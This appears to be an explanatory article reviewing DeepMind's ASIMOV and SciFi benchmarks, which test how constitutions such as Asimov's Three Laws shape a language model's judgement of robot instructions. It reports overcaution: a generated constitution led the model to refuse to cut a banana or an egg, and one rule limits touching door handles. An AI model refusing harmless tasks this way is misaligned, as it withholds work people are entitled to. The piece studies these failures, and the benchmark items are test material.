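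- **Images:** the team started with ordinary pictures from homes and offices. Google's model Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator made it. Gemini then wrote several contexts and instructions for each picture. Picking up the chainsaw might be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the table.
- **Injuries:** Gemini turned reports from American emergency departments into situations just before an accident. In one, a school custodian has mopped a hallway and can either put up warning signs or leave without doing so.
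- **Dilemmas:** these questions involve conflicting goals, many of them from science fiction.

People then voted on whether the instructions were desirable, which produced 1,140 labels. A model's score is the share of its judgements that match these labels.

Gemini also wrote rules that would prevent the bad outcomes in the pictures. One reads, "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The team had the model assemble a constitution by going through the rules one by one and adding only those that raised no ethical problem and were not already covered.

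The team then used a language model to amend the rules automatically. The model invented a situation in which following a rule would be wrong, rewrote the rule to deal with it, and repeated the process until it found no more such situations or reached a set number of rounds. For the First Law, it invented the case of a patient who needs surgery. A robot that may never injure a human being could not make an incision, so the model amended the law to let the robot cause harm in order to minimise harm overall. Weng, Chen and Sun had also used surgery as a hard case for the First Law.

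### How the Three Laws scored

The team compared 339 constitutions using Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table shows some of the results. For the last column, the team reversed the model's sense of good and bad but still required it to follow its constitution.

| Rules | Length in characters | Agreement with people | Agreement with reversed judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
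| Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| 32 generated rules, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The Three Laws scored only 1.5 percentage points higher than no rules. With 1,140 labels, chance could shift each score by about one point. The comparison also favours the laws, because a model with a constitution is tested on whether an instruction violates it, while a model without one is tested on whether the instruction is desirable, which Sermanet and colleagues consider a more ambiguous question.

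The results for injuries are just as close. With the Three Laws, Gemini's score fell from 89.7% to 87.6%, while that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo rose from 90.6% to 92.0%. People had labelled only 163 answers in this part, so each change amounts to a handful of answers. A generated list of just six rules made a bigger difference, raising Gemini's score to 94.7%.

A constitution consisting only of the words "Do no harm" scored 86.3% on the whole benchmark, higher than the Three Laws. Those three words can hardly teach a model about specific hazards such as chainsaws or wet floors. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that a high score for a short constitution may reflect the model's training more than the rules. Even without any laws, the model agreed with people on more than four out of five questions, whereas Asimov's robots depended on their laws to be safe.

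The rules mattered much more when the model's judgement was unreliable. When its sense of good and bad was reversed, its answers matched people's on only a third of the questions without a constitution, about two-thirds with the Three Laws, and four-fifths with the longest list. The researchers attribute this to specific rules leaving less to judgement. A model can tell whether a robot has left a fenced area without a sense of right and wrong, but it needs one to apply the word "harm".

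Long constitutions are slow to process and hard to review. The best one has almost 300,000 characters, around 100 printed pages, and the model has to process them each time it checks an instruction, which may take more time than a moving robot has. People should also read a constitution before they use it, as Sermanet and colleagues recommend, but few would read 100 pages of overlapping rules carefully.

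They would have good reason to, because some of the generated rules are strange. One tells the robot to avoid touching door handles "without adult supervision". In a live test over video, the model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg because it classified the egg as a living thing. The researchers count only the banana objection as a clear mistake, since some people object to eating eggs.

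Amending the rules had equally unpredictable effects. It raised the score of the list of 32 rules but lowered that of the Three Laws, even though the surgery amendment seems sensible. An amendment that solves one case can create a loophole in others. A robot allowed to cause harm to minimise harm has to estimate which harm is greater, the same difficulty Clarke found in the Zeroth Law.

### Questions from science fiction

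A companion paper, *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), used stories as its source. Gemini listed 824 films, series, novels and science books in which a robot or an AI makes an important decision. It then described each decision from memory and invented good and bad alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers, and more than 13,000 rules. When merging rules into one list of 128, the program rejected 1,446 as redundant and 579 as ethically problematic.

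Three people labelled 264 of the answers, which came from six works, including "Runaround", *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. The main results cover the 189 answers on which all three agreed.

| Who or what decided | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| The robot or AI in the original story | 21.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro without rules | 79.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the Three Laws | 91.0% |
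| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the Three Laws, amended once | 95.8% |

The Three Laws did much better here than on the ASIMOV Benchmark, and the amended version matched the highest score in the paper. The original and amended laws differed by nine answers out of 189. The same amendment lowered the laws' score on the ASIMOV Benchmark from 85.1% to 83.0%, so neither test shows that it makes the laws better in general.

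The low score for the stories reflects the needs of fiction more than the behaviour of real machines, because plots often depend on a machine behaving badly. The questions are also fairly easy, since they leave out every answer on which the three people disagreed. Some are about whether an AI should start a nuclear war, which a model would likely get right without a constitution. The model may also have recognised the stories, although the researchers removed the characters' names and most of the alternative answers were new.

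*SciFi-Benchmark* goes further and treats the results as evidence against the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. In his best-known example, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. The researchers think a generally intelligent system would understand that nobody wanted this. They are probably right, but Bostrom's thesis is about what a system pursues rather than what it understands, and a model can pick the answer people prefer without sharing that preference.

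### From judging an instruction to moving an arm

Both Google DeepMind papers tested whether a model recognises a bad instruction, without requiring a robot to carry out a good one. The questions also included much of the information that a robot would have to work out for itself. For example, the custodian's question includes the facts that the floor is wet and that students are about to arrive. A cleaning robot would have to notice the water, know the timetable, and realise that the two together are dangerous. Even if it then correctly decided to put up a sign, it could hit a student with the sign while moving it into place.

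Much stronger successors to Gemini and GPT-4 Turbo have come out since these tests and would probably score higher. That would not close this gap, because the benchmark doesn't measure how hard a robot grips or how quickly it stops. Sermanet and colleagues agree that a constitution alone is not enough. They propose a separate "safety brain" that checks each command before it reaches the robot's body, much like the ethical layer on the NAO, but they did not build it.

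The gap matters because, as Sermanet and colleagues point out, developers are already using such models to control robots that can touch people. A model that correctly decides to keep a robot away from someone may still miscalculate the distance or stop the arm too late.

A more direct test of the Three Laws would include simulated people, run the same tasks with and without the laws, and count injuries as well as completed tasks. It would need many attempts, because serious injuries should be rare. A robot that injured nobody in 100 independent attempts could still have a true injury rate as high as 3%, since a robot with that rate would have about a one in twenty chance of the same result (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a care robot that lifts patients ten times a day would injure someone about every three days.
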